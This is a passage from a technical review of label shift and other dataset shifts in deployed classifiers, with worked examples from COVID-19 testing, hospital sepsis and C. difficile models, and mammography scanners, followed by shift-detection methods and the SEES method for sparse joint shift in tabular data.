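*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) motivates the label-shift assumption with the rising share of diseased people among those tested during an epidemic, but that share depends on the testing rules as well as on the number of infections. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) uses COVID-19 as an example of how label shift fails, since treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself changed along with the positive rate.

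*Individualized Prediction of SARS-CoV-2 Infection in Mexico City Municipality* describes such changes over six waves. New variants appeared, vaccination moved from older to younger people, and easier access to testing added more negative results to the records. The variables that distinguished infected from uninfected people also changed from wave to wave.

The effect on a classifier can be large. *An investigation into the impact of temporality on COVID-19 infection and mortality* used 1,061,709 people's records of symptoms, other illnesses and travel. The table shows how a logistic regression model trained on 2020 data performed in each year, and the results an adjusted count would give using the model's 2020 error rates.

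| Year | Sensitivity | Specificity | Actual positive share | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 55.4% | 65.5% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 2021 | 56.9% | 60.6% | 26.2% | 45% |
| 2022 | 49.2% | 72.0% | 28.6% | −2% |

The actual share fell in 2021, but the estimate rose by 12 points. In 2022 the estimate was below zero, although more than a quarter of the people were infected. The model was weak, with s − f of only 0.21, so changes of five to seven points in its error rates were enough to make the estimates this wrong. New variants and vaccination may have contributed as much as new testing rules.

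Data from a hospital in Linz, Austria, provide clearer evidence about who gets tested. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* (2022), Roland, Böck and colleagues trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 from routine blood tests. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random infected patient higher than a random uninfected one. For a fixed classifier, AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, so label shift cannot change it.

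In Roland and colleagues' first evaluation, most of the uninfected patients came from 2019, before the virus had reached Austria, and one of the two best models had an AUROC of 0.963. Its AUROC fell to 0.917 in the second evaluation, where all the test patients came from 2020 and doctors had sent each of them for a PCR test. The infected patients came from 2020 in both evaluations, so the change in the uninfected patients probably accounts for most of the drop. Roland and colleagues suggest that patients with typical symptoms have similar blood values whether or not they are infected.

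In a third evaluation, they trained the models on data up to October 2020 and tested them on November and December. The AUROC fell again, to 0.814, and the positive share of the test data rose from 8% to 32%. This drop is harder to interpret because the patients and the virus may have changed, and the models also had fewer infected patients to learn from. The hospital recorded 291 infected cases from March to October, compared with 1,037 in the whole pandemic dataset.

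Triage models face the same problem. *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model* evaluated a model for emergency patients with suspected COVID-19. The share of patients with a bad outcome ranged from 2% to 36% across waves. The study lists spectrum effects, overfitting and differences in the outcome itself as possible reasons the model performed worse in new groups.

### Hospital models when the patients change

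The pandemic also changed the patients that existing hospital models assessed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The study compared the periods three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

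| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients. Cancellations alone can't explain it, because even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, there would have been 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or only 14%. The remaining or newly admitted patients must therefore have triggered alerts more often.

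Adjusting the count would attribute the whole rise to sepsis and give an increase of at least 11 points. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the true increase is unknown. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays across four US health systems. Under label shift, AUROC would differ between systems only because of sampling error.

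An intake rule can change inside the software, as it did for Michigan's model for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) followed the model from validation on stored records to live use. The validation identified inpatients by an administrative code. Because this code can change during a stay, the live system used the hospital's census of current patients instead.

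The AUROC was 0.778 in the stored records for 2019–20 and 0.767 in live use in 2020–21, a difference well within sampling error. The share of flagged patients who had the infection changed more, falling from 3.6% to 2.6%. Label shift would have raised it to about 4.1%, because the share of all patients who had the infection rose from 0.62% to 0.70%.

To find the cause, Ötles and colleagues extracted the second year's inputs again, this time from the stored records. The AUROC rose to 0.783, so they attribute the drop mainly to differences in the live data, such as incomplete medication histories. But both versions of the second-year data contain the same 26,864 hospital stays, so comparing them can't show the effect of the new way of identifying inpatients, which is part of the difference between the years. Most of the increase in the model's squared prediction error, from 0.163 to 0.189,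 also arose between the years and not from the live data.

The laboratory later changed its definition of an infection. In the first study, it tested for the bacterium's antigen and toxin, and used PCR only if the two results disagreed. By the time of *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025), it started with PCR and counted an infection only if a toxin test was also positive. Before the hospital began acting on the model's alerts, it recorded 18.6 positive PCR tests but only 5.8 infections per 10,000 patient-days. The old rule would have counted many of the positive PCR tests that the new rule excluded, so error rates measured under one rule don't apply under the other.

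A more recent paper, *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026), tested a model that predicts death after surgery. Its developers had trained it on inpatients and outpatients from two hospitals and six surgery centers at UCLA, but the deployment was deliberately limited to inpatients at the larger hospital, which treats sicker patients. The live version's AUROC was 0.87, down from 0.925.

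Leaving out outpatients removes many easily recognized survivors, which would lower the AUROC in the same way as in Linz. But the live version also used 32 inputs instead of 58, so the change in patients may explain only part of the drop. Running the smaller model on the original test patients would separate the two effects.

When triage flags a fixed share of patients by rank, an adjusted count with fixed error rates can't detect a change in prevalence. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm that estimates each patient's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined a cutoff that flags the 10% of patients with the highest scores. Because the positive rate is always 10%, an adjusted count using the 2016 error rates gives a risk of 3.8% every year,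 even though the true risk had fallen to 3.0% by the last year of the study.

The algorithm's average predicted risk was 3.7% in both the first and last years, so an estimate based on covariate shift would also have missed the fall. Veterans' use of office visits, telehealth and hospital care changed during the pandemic. The algorithm used all three as inputs, and hospitalization was also part of the outcome it predicted.

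### Records that reveal a change in intake

Routine records can reveal a change in intake sooner than the classifier's outputs do. One week after the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals in the sepsis study had 8,593 patients, 16% fewer than two weeks earlier, but were still generating only about 900 alerts a day. Surgery schedules would have shown one reason for the fall in patients.

Admission sources and laboratory orders are also useful for detecting shift. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicts death in hospital, using data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their test compared the model's outputs between patient groups without using labels. It detected differences for patients from nursing homes and other acute care hospitals, and after one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood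 tests. It found a shift in April 2020 but not over the pandemic period as a whole, so comparing long periods can miss a temporary change in intake.

Analysts can check label shift itself if the labelled source records contain the same administrative details. The mixture condition applies to the average of each recorded attribute, so each attribute gives its own estimate of prevalence, and these estimates should agree if label shift holds. In the symptom example, everyone tested after the restriction has the symptom, but under label shift at most 70% would.

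This check can be run on published figures from Linz. The table uses the 2019 patients as the uninfected class and compares both classes with the patients whom doctors sent for a PCR test in 2020.

| Attribute | Patients from 2019 | Infected patients | Patients sent for PCR | Implied share infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.8 years | 64.3 years | 58.0 years | 45% |
| Inpatients | 60.4% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 101% |
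| Women | 52.1% | 43.9% | 51.6% | 6% |

About 12% of the patients sent for PCR were infected. The three estimates disagree too much for label shift from 2019 to hold, and an analyst could have discovered this from age and admission type, without PCR results for the new patients. The inpatient share also suggests that label shift failed because doctors mostly tested people who were already in the hospital, whether or not they had the virus.

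For referrals, the useful records show who referred the patient, why, and whether the patient had already had the same test. Vijfschagt and colleagues found that many studies did not even describe the setting clearly. The two changes at Michigan would have been easier to find because the database query that selects patients and the laboratory's testing protocol are both written documents. Developers could have compared the versions used for validation with those in force at deployment.

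## Medical imaging models on new scanners and at new hospitals

A new scanner can break the label-shift assumption even if a hospital's patients stay the same. If the scanner makes everyone's images sharper or darker, this acquisition shift changes p(x|y) for every class. By contrast, a condition that looks like the disease changes p(x|y) only for people without the disease.

The classifier's scores usually change with the images. Suppose scores in the screening program follow bell curves with the same spread in both classes, and the classifier flags 90% of diseased people and 10% of healthy people. A new scanner then raises every score by about half a standard deviation. More people in both classes score above the threshold, so sensitivity rises to 96% and the false positive rate to 22%. Prevalence is still 5%, but 26% of patients test positive, and the adjusted count gives a prevalence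 of 20%. These are the same figures as when prevalence really rose to 20%.

The AUROC stays the same in this example because raising every score equally preserves their order. A stable AUROC is therefore not evidence for label shift, even though a change in AUROC was evidence against it in the blood tests from Linz. The full distribution of scores is more informative. The lowest scores come almost entirely from healthy people, and they have risen too, so even the best mixture of the old classes differs from the new distribution by about 9 percentage points. A mixture test on several hundred patients would probably detect this difference.

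Moving a model to another hospital usually changes more than the scanner. Castro and colleagues describe a model developed on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older patients and then deployed on conventional 1.5-tesla scanners. The image quality differs, but so does the patients' age distribution, which affects how their brains look and which types of tumour they have.

### Breast screening on different machines

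In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer in mammograms. They chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on images from a Hologic machine, then tested the network on images from three other manufacturers' machines. The AUROC remained stable on all of them, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted.

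The worst result was on an IMS Giotto machine in Hungary, where Youden's J was 0.295. Correcting for the scanner raised it to 0.651, which implies a sensitivity and specificity of about 83% each. The scanner probably raised the scores. The reported calibration error doubled on the new images, and scores that are too low can't cause a large error when only about 2% of images show cancer. If it did raise them, 53% to 71% of the Giotto images tested positive. An adjusted count using the 83% rates would then put the share of images with cancer between 55% and 82%, when the true share was 1.8%.

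Unsupervised prediction alignment corrects the model's scores by matching their distribution on the new scanner to the distribution on the old one. For example, it replaces a score at the 90th percentile on the new scanner with the 90th-percentile score on the old one. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough. The method assumes that prevalence is roughly unchanged, so it treats any change in the scores as an effect of the scanner, whereas the label-shift correction treats it as a change in prevalence.

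Each correction does harm in the setting the other is meant for. If prevalence in the screening program really rose from 5% to 20%, alignment would push the positive rate from 26% back to 14%, and the classifier would miss at least 6 of every 20 people with the disease. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore advise against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unknown. They suggest waiting a few days before correcting, so that staff can look for other causes.

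*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) retrospectively evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 women at five UK screening services. The system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic model. Across all machines, its sensitivity was 54.1% and its false positive rate was 5.7%, counting cancers that appeared within 39 months.

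With those rates, the adjusted count gives a cancer prevalence of 1.2% for the older machine and 10.7% for the newer one. The true prevalence was 1.7% overall and no higher than 1.9% at any service. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the confidence interval for the newer machine's recall rate is only 10.0% to 11.8%.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the system at 12 screening sites in London without letting it influence care. They aimed to keep its recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. In the first weeks, it recalled 11.3% of women at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, while the human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team raised the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

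An increase in cancer probably doesn't explain the high recall rates. Cancers found at screening made up 0.79% of cases in the live study and 0.76% in the retrospective one, and the AUROC was 0.98 in both. The data used to set the threshold was eight years older than the live test, and Kelly and colleagues point to newer machines, a different case mix and human readers who had become more specific in that time. The change in the readers can't have raised the system's own recall rate, but it may have affected which cancers they found and therefore the labels.

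Developers can try to predict such effects before deployment. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tests classifiers on generated images that imitate other scanners. On EMBED, a large American mammography dataset, real scanner changes substantially lowered AUROC, by amounts that varied between scanners. Tests on the generated images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of model-scanner combinations but underestimated its size, so they are more useful for warning of a change than for estimating new error rates.

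### Detecting a change in the images

European regulations require manufacturers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) examines how a manufacturer could do this for a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. It uses 130,486 retinal images from California to compare three tests that need no labels from the target data.

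One test compares the model's outputs on source and target images, as in the previous sections. Another trains a second network to tell source images from target images and checks whether it does better than chance on held-out images. A third uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of images are.

To calculate an MMD, a network first reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features. A kernel then gives each pair of images a similarity, which is close to 1 if their features are nearly the same and close to 0 if they are very different. The squared MMD is

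MMD² = average similarity of two source images + average similarity of two target images − 2 × average similarity of a source image and a target image

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages agree apart from sampling error and the result is near zero. If the averages within the two sets are 0.60 and 0.62, and the average across them is 0.55, the result is 0.12. A permutation test checks whether a difference this large could easily arise by chance. It pools the images, divides them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates the MMD, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as that of the original two sets.

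In Koch and colleagues' data, the retinopathy model had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 99% on images of excellent quality, and 66% and 97% on images of adequate quality. If a clinic with a true prevalence of 10% had only adequate images, an adjusted count using the rates for excellent images would put the prevalence at almost 13%. With 1,000 training images, the classifier-based test detected a change from images of mixed quality to only adequate ones 81% of the time from 100 test images, and every time from 500.

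A change in the mix of male and female patients was much harder to detect. Only the classifier-based test detected it, and that test needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. None of the tests identifies the kind of shift. Koch and colleagues warn that a shift doesn't necessarily make a model perform worse, so they treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### Identifying the kind of shift

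*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for identifying the type of shift. It uses a labelled reference set from the source and unlabelled images from the target to classify any shift as prevalence shift, covariate shift, or a mixture of both.

The framework combines tests on the classifier's outputs with an MMD test on features from a separate, self-supervised network. This network learns without labels, for example by matching altered copies of the same image. A pneumonia classifier's features mainly reflect signs of pneumonia, but self-supervised features also reflect other characteristics of an image, such as traces of the scanner or the patient's sex.

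1. Compare the outputs on the reference and target images with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class, and compare the features with an MMD test. If no test is significant after a correction for multiple testing, report no shift.
2. Otherwise, estimate the target class proportions under the label-shift assumption.
3. Resample the reference set so that its class proportions match the estimate.
4. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ significantly, report a prevalence shift.
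5. If the features still differ, compare the outputs again to decide whether prevalence has changed as well.

For the estimate in step 2, they look for class weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y) that satisfy, for every class i,

p(i) = average over target images of p(i|x) / Σⱼ w(j) p(j|x)

Under label shift, the denominator equals q(x)/p(x). Dividing by it turns an average over target images into an average over source images, which must equal the source proportion p(i). If p(x|y) has changed, the denominator no longer equals this ratio, and the weights can be wrong.

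The final diagnosis depends on the tests as follows.

| Features after resampling | Outputs before resampling | Outputs after resampling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Either result | Not needed | Prevalence shift |
| Differ | Differ | No significant difference | Mixed shift |
| Differ | Differ | Differ | Covariate shift only |
| Differ | No significant difference | Either result | Covariate shift only |

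Roschewitz and colleagues evaluated the framework on detecting pneumonia in two collections of chest X-rays, grading breast density into four classes in the EMBED mammograms, and detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal images from three public datasets. They created the shifts by resampling. In the Spanish chest X-rays, for example, they raised the share of pneumonia from 4% to 20% or 30%, or changed one of the two scanners' share of images from 42% to 25% or 75%.

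For each shift, they drew a reference set and a target set 200 times and counted how often the diagnosis was right. Each target set had 100 to 1,000 chest X-rays or retinal images, or 50 to 250 mammography exams with four images each. Each reference set had 2,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 retinal images or 1,000 mammography exams. In the permutation test, they kept the images from each exam together because separating them would cause false alarms.

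### What the framework detected

With 250 mammography exams, MMD tests on the features of trained networks detected at least 80% of scanner shifts, while output tests detected 25%. The output tests were better at detecting changes in prevalence, for which the feature tests detected fewer than half of the shifts on average. When there was no shift, false alarm rates were generally near the intended 5%, though somewhat higher for the output tests on mammograms.

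Prevalence estimates, which depend only on the outputs, could still be wrong despite the low detection rate of 25%. A change of four or five percentage points in the positive rate can easily go undetected in a sample of 1,000 images, and in the screening program a five-point change would alter the estimate by about six points. These experiments also changed only the mix of scanners, with the main mammography scanner's share falling from 79% to 55% or 33%, so the effect on the scores was smaller than if a hospital had replaced all its machines.

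The next table shows how often the whole framework gave the correct diagnosis, averaged over datasets and sizes of shift.

| True shift | Target sample | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 images | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 images | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 images, or 250 mammography exams | 89% |
| Mixed | 1,000 images | 85% |

Accuracy on mixed shifts, where both the scanner or site and the prevalence changed, varied widely around the average. The method diagnosed the shift correctly every time for the retinal images, but only 79% of the time for mammograms and 77% for the Spanish chest X-rays. The conference version that Roschewitz and colleagues published in 2025 gives an accuracy of 91% for prevalence shifts with 500 images, up from 85%, because it leaves out one of the chest X-ray datasets and not because the method improved.

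### Assumptions behind the diagnosis

The framework assumes label shift to estimate the prevalence and then checks whether the result fits, much like the reweighted comparison of Lipton and colleagues. A good fit therefore doesn't rule out a look-alike condition, which the framework would classify as a prevalence shift.

A poor fit is also hard to interpret, because the prevalence estimate may be wrong. Suppose the new scanner in the opening example raises every score while prevalence stays at 5%. The framework would estimate a prevalence of about 20% and resample the reference set to match. This would reduce the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative output distributions from 20 percentage points to about 11. With 100 target images, an output test would usually detect the first gap but often miss the second. If it misses the second and the features still differ, the diagnosis would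 be a mixed shift, although prevalence has not changed.

The opposite error can occur when both the scanner and the prevalence have changed. If the scanner affects the scores so strongly that no prevalence can make the outputs match, they will still differ after resampling, and the framework will diagnose only covariate shift. The rule for mixed shifts therefore works best when the scanner detectably changes the features but hardly affects the classifier's outputs. A reviewer of the 2025 paper raised a related doubt, that outputs can't distinguish a change in the labels from a model that generalizes poorly. Roschewitz and colleagues agreed that different shifts can affect the outputs in similar ways, and said they also used image features for this reason.

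Resampling makes the diagnosis easier than it would be in practice. Resampling by class guarantees label shift, and resampling by scanner only changes the proportions of scanners already in the reference set. The experiments don't cover scanners missing from the reference set, or the gradual changes in patients, staff and equipment that hospitals experience.

The probability that a particular diagnosis is right depends on how common each kind of shift is, as well as on the framework's accuracy. With 1,000 images, the framework recognizes 95% of prevalence shifts but misclassifies 15% of mixed ones. Suppose that nine out of ten shifts at a hospital are mixed and the rest are prevalence shifts. If the framework mistakes every misclassified mixed shift for a prevalence shift, only 41% of its prevalence-shift diagnoses are correct. Some of the errors will be of other kinds, so the true figure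 would be higher. The calculation still matters because real moves between hospitals often involve several shifts, as the move from Duke to Emory did.

### What "covariate shift" means here

In this framework, covariate shift means any difference in the features that remains after resampling. A new scanner can cause it, but so can a different mix of mild and severe disease, a change in the patients' sex or age, or a condition missing from the reference set. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't distinguish population changes from acquisition changes. Their suggested remedy for acquisition shifts, making the images look more alike, would not correct a change in disease severity.

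Covariate shift also requires p(y|x) to stay fixed, and no step checks this. Published accounts differ on whether scanner changes meet that condition. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists them as a common cause of covariate shift, with p(y|x) stable. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) treats different imaging equipment as the converse of label shift, where p(y) stays fixed and p(x|y) changes.

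Either description can be right, depending on the source data. If the source includes both scanners and each image shows which one produced it, changing the mix of scanners amounts to selecting cases based only on the image. Then p(y|x) stays fixed, as it does under a testing rule that depends only on recorded symptoms, and averaging the source probabilities over the target images gives the correct prevalence. If the scanner is new, the source contains no images like those in the target, so it is little use to know that p(y|x) is fixed, because nobody has measured it for such images.

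The 2024 version of the paper also defines prevalence shift incorrectly, as a change in p(y) while p(y|x) stays the same, which would make it a special case of covariate shift. The procedure instead checks whether p(x|y) is unchanged, which is the usual label-shift assumption. After a reviewer questioned the definition, Roschewitz and colleagues replied that they had meant p(x|y), and the published version is correct. The error doesn't affect the experiments, but anyone who relied on the 2024 definition would choose the wrong correction.

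### Changes that affect features but not outputs

A prevalence estimate can still be valid when the features differ, because the weaker assumption of Vaz and colleagues requires only the scores to keep their distribution within each class. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same apart from rounding error. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm in all six experiments, and a test on the outputs raised none.

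If such a change occurred in a hospital, an adjusted count would be as accurate as before. The framework of Roschewitz and colleagues could still report a covariate shift, which would discourage the hospital from using a valid correction.

Badea and colleagues also applied 30 alterations to the X-rays themselves, including changes in brightness, contrast, blur and rotation. Across both classifiers, feature tests raised alarms for 97% of the alterations and output tests for 52%. A feature test is therefore likely to flag almost any new device, even one with little effect on the scores. But the classifiers were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and the alterations only approximate the effects of a real machine.

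In an experiment with two other networks, they shifted the features just enough to add the same amount to the classifier's raw score for every patient. The output test detected all four of the larger shifts, and the feature test detected none of them. This kind of change, which also occurs in the opening example, would bias a prevalence estimate. If the features in step 4 were equally insensitive, the framework would diagnose a prevalence shift. However, Roschewitz and colleagues use a separate self-supervised network, which might detect the change in the images that raised the scores.

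### Comparing machines at the same hospital

Analysts can avoid some of this ambiguity by recording which machine produced each image. If two machines run side by side and staff assign patients to them without regard to disease, prevalence should be the same on both, so their adjusted counts should agree apart from sampling error. Kelly and colleagues' two Hologic models gave 1.2% and 10.7%, and an analyst could have found that difference without waiting for cancer diagnoses. When a hospital phases in a new scanner, the changeover is a good time to make this comparison.

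The comparison between machines fails if sicker patients go to a particular one. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes pneumonia models that relied on the markers that portable machines leave on images from intensive care. If a hospital starts using portable machines on ordinary wards, such a model will give higher scores to patients who are no more likely to have pneumonia. The difference in scores between machines then reflects both the patients and the equipment, and separating the two effects requires diagnoses from patients scanned on each machine.

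Few hospitals yet have the monitoring to make such comparisons routinely. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in simulation, found few reports of monitoring systems in operation. Most of the evidence on identifying the cause of a shift therefore still comes from archives that researchers have resampled or altered. In the London deployment, the machines, the readers and the patients had all changed, which made the causes much harder to separate.

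## Tabular data in which a few features shift with the label

A table of customer or patient records has named columns, so an analyst can ask which columns changed along with the label, which is hard to do with the pixels of an image. Chen and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who builds a model to predict which customers will leave. Two years later, the share of customers who leave has risen in some states and fallen in others. Within each state, the other columns have the same distribution as before, both among customers who leave and among those who stay.

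Suppose a company has the same number of customers in states A and B, and uses complaints as a sign that a customer will leave. The customer's state is also an input, and the leavers now come from a different mix of states, so the label-shift assumption fails.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers who complain | 80% | 60% |
| Stayers who complain | 10% | 30% |
| Churn, source | 20% | 20% |
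| Churn, target | 40% | 10% |
| All customers who complain, target | 38% | 33% |

Total churn has risen from 20% to 25%. In the source as a whole, 70% of leavers and 20% of stayers complained. In the target, 35.5% of customers complain, so the adjusted count estimates churn at (0.355 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20), or 31%. The correction is worse for individual customers. A complaining customer in state B had a 33% probability of leaving in the source and has an 18% probability in the target, but the label-shift correction raises the estimate to 47%.

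An adjusted count within each state gives the right answers, which are (0.38 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 40% for state A and (0.33 − 0.30)/(0.60 − 0.30) = 10% for state B.

### Sparse joint shift

Chen and colleagues call this kind of change sparse joint shift, or SJS. Let x_I be the features that shift with the label and x_R the remaining features. SJS requires that

q(x_R | x_I, y) = p(x_R | x_I, y)

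The joint distribution of x_I and y may change in any way. If at most m features shift, the change is an m-SJS. When m = 0, the definition becomes ordinary label shift.

SJS also includes sparse covariate shift, in which the distribution of a few features changes but the distribution of the label and the other features given those few does not. This would happen if many customers moved from state A to state B but churn within each state stayed the same. Covariate shift in many features is generally not SJS, but if every feature may shift, the definition allows any change.

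The assumption is most plausible when the shifted features are background characteristics and the remaining features are effects of the label. For example, a disease may become more common among older people while its symptoms at a given age stay the same. The causal argument for label shift then applies within each age group, with the same limits as before.

### When the shifted features are unknown

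If the company knows that only the state shifted with churn, it can treat each state as a separate label-shift problem. But if it knows only that at most one feature shifted, the two columns in the example are not enough, because complaints may have shifted with churn instead, while the distribution of state given complaints and churn stayed the same.

Among source customers who complained, 57% of leavers and 25% of stayers lived in state A. In the target, 54% of complaining customers live there, so under this explanation 89% of them are leavers. The same calculation for customers who don't complain gives 36%. Total churn would then be 55%, more than twice the true 25%. Both explanations still exactly reproduce the target share of every combination of state and complaint.

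A third column can show which explanation is right. Suppose that 70% of leavers and 20% of stayers use the service less than they used to, regardless of state and complaints. The two explanations lead to the most different predictions for complaining customers in state B. If the state shifted, 18% of them are leavers and 29% should show falling use. If complaints shifted, 82% are leavers and 61% should show falling use. The company can measure how many show falling use without knowing who will leave.

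The identifiability theorem of Chen and colleagues generalizes this example. When we fix the values of the features that really shifted and of a rival set of at most m features, the distributions of the remaining features in the different classes must be linearly independent. With two classes, this means that these distributions must differ for every combination of fixed values. If this holds for every rival set, only one joint distribution of features and labels fits both the target data and the SJS assumption.

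The true set and a rival set can together contain 2m features. Once m reaches half the number of features, the two sets can cover every feature and leave none to tell the classes apart, so the condition fails. In the example with m = 1, the two sets covered both columns, state and complaints.

The estimate can still be wrong when the SJS assumption is false. If a price rise in state B makes loyal customers complain and cut their use exactly as leavers do, the estimate will include them among the leavers.

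### How SEES estimates the shift

Chen and colleagues' method is called SEES, for shift estimation and explanation under SJS. It mainly estimates how much a model's accuracy has changed, but it also gives the new class proportions.

1. Describe the target by a weight function w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y). Under SJS, this depends only on the label and the shifted features. In the churn example, it is 2 for leavers and 0.75 for stayers in state A, and 0.5 and 1.125 in state B.
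2. Find the weights that bring the reweighted source inputs, Σ_y w(x, y) p(x, y), as close as possible to the target inputs q(x), while letting the weights depend on at most m features.
3. Weight the model's errors on labeled source cases by w. The weighted error rate minus the original one is the estimated change in performance.
4. Report the features on which the weights depend as the explanation of the shift.

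The version for continuous features, SEES-c, builds w from simple functions of the features, with a separate set of non-negative coefficients for each class. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which makes the fit a form of maximum likelihood, and it takes p(y|x) from the classifier. A penalty on the coefficients favors weights that depend on few features. (The printed objective adds this penalty to a quantity it maximizes, which would favor more features, so the sign is probably a misprint.)

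The simple functions limit the shifts SEES-c can represent. In the experiments, the functions for continuous features were linear. Because the coefficients can't be negative, the weight for a class can rise with age but never fall, so this version can't represent a shift towards younger customers unless the analyst adds other functions.

SEES-d, the version for discrete features, tries every set of m features and allows a separate weight for each combination of their values and the label. It compares smaller tables because comparing the full distribution of inputs would take too long. Each table contains the candidate features, enough others to make 2m in total, and the classifier's prediction. For each candidate set, SEES-d uses linear regression to find the weights that minimize the squared differences. If the shift is exactly an m-SJS and the tables distinguish the classes well enough,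 SEES-d finds the right features with high probability given enough data. The error in the weights then shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes.

### Simulated shifts

Chen and colleagues first tested SEES on shifts they created by sampling from three datasets, which covered bank customers, COVID-19 tests in Israel and credit card defaults. In their main example, they predicted whether a person would test positive for COVID-19. In the source data, the positive rate was 40% among both older and younger people. In the target data, it was 80% among older people and 50% among younger people, while the sizes of the two age groups stayed the same.

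The experiment compared SEES with the black box method of Lipton and colleagues, which assumes label shift, and with two methods that assume covariate shift. Of these two, KLIEP estimates the density ratio q(x)/p(x) directly, and DLU trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, and its actual accuracy changed by 15.5 percentage points.

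| Method | Assumption | Mean squared error of the weights | Estimated change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | SJS | 0.003 | 18.4 points |
| SEES-d | SJS | 0.002 | 16.7 points |
| Black box | Label shift | 0.144 | 26.3 points |
| KLIEP | Covariate shift | 0.573 | 1.6 points |
| DLU | Covariate shift | 0.320 | 0.4 points |

SEES-d also correctly identified age as the shifted feature, although age was one of the few features whose overall distribution had not changed. A monitor that checks each feature for a changed distribution would have flagged the wrong ones.

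SEES-d's estimates were less stable than they appear in this comparison. Chen and colleagues report that its estimated change in accuracy had a variance of 0.0033 over 200 repetitions, and they describe every method's variance as small. If they measured accuracy as a fraction, as seems likely from the other variances, the standard deviation is almost 6 percentage points, more than a third of the true change. For SEES-c, it is about 0.4 points.

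On all three datasets, the errors of both SEES versions fell as the samples grew, while those of the black box method and KLIEP hardly changed. SEES generally became less accurate as more features shifted with the label. When only the label shifted, it did slightly worse than the black box method.

SEES-d requires the user to set a limit on how many features may shift. When three features had shifted, its error was similar for limits from two to five, but limits far from the true number increased the error. At limits of four and five, the theorem no longer guarantees a unique answer for this dataset, so losing that guarantee doesn't necessarily make the estimate much worse.

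Chen and colleagues drew cases at random given the label and the chosen features, so these simulations made the assumption true by construction, as resampling by class does.

### Natural shifts between states and years

The more informative experiments use US census records. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from one state or year and estimated its accuracy in another. The next table gives the root mean square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

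| Task | Source and target | SEES-c | SEES-d | Black box | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person employed? | California, Puerto Rico, Iowa, Wisconsin | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Is income above $50,000? | Colorado, California, Kansas, Ohio | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Is the person insured? | Iowa in 2014, 2016 and 2018 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The headline error reduction of up to 66% comes from comparing SEES-c with KLIEP on insurance. Compared with the label-shift method, SEES-c reduced the error by 44% for employment, 37% for income and 19% for insurance. SEES-d was slightly worse than the label-shift method on insurance. Four states give only 12 ordered pairs and three years give six, so small differences between methods mean little.

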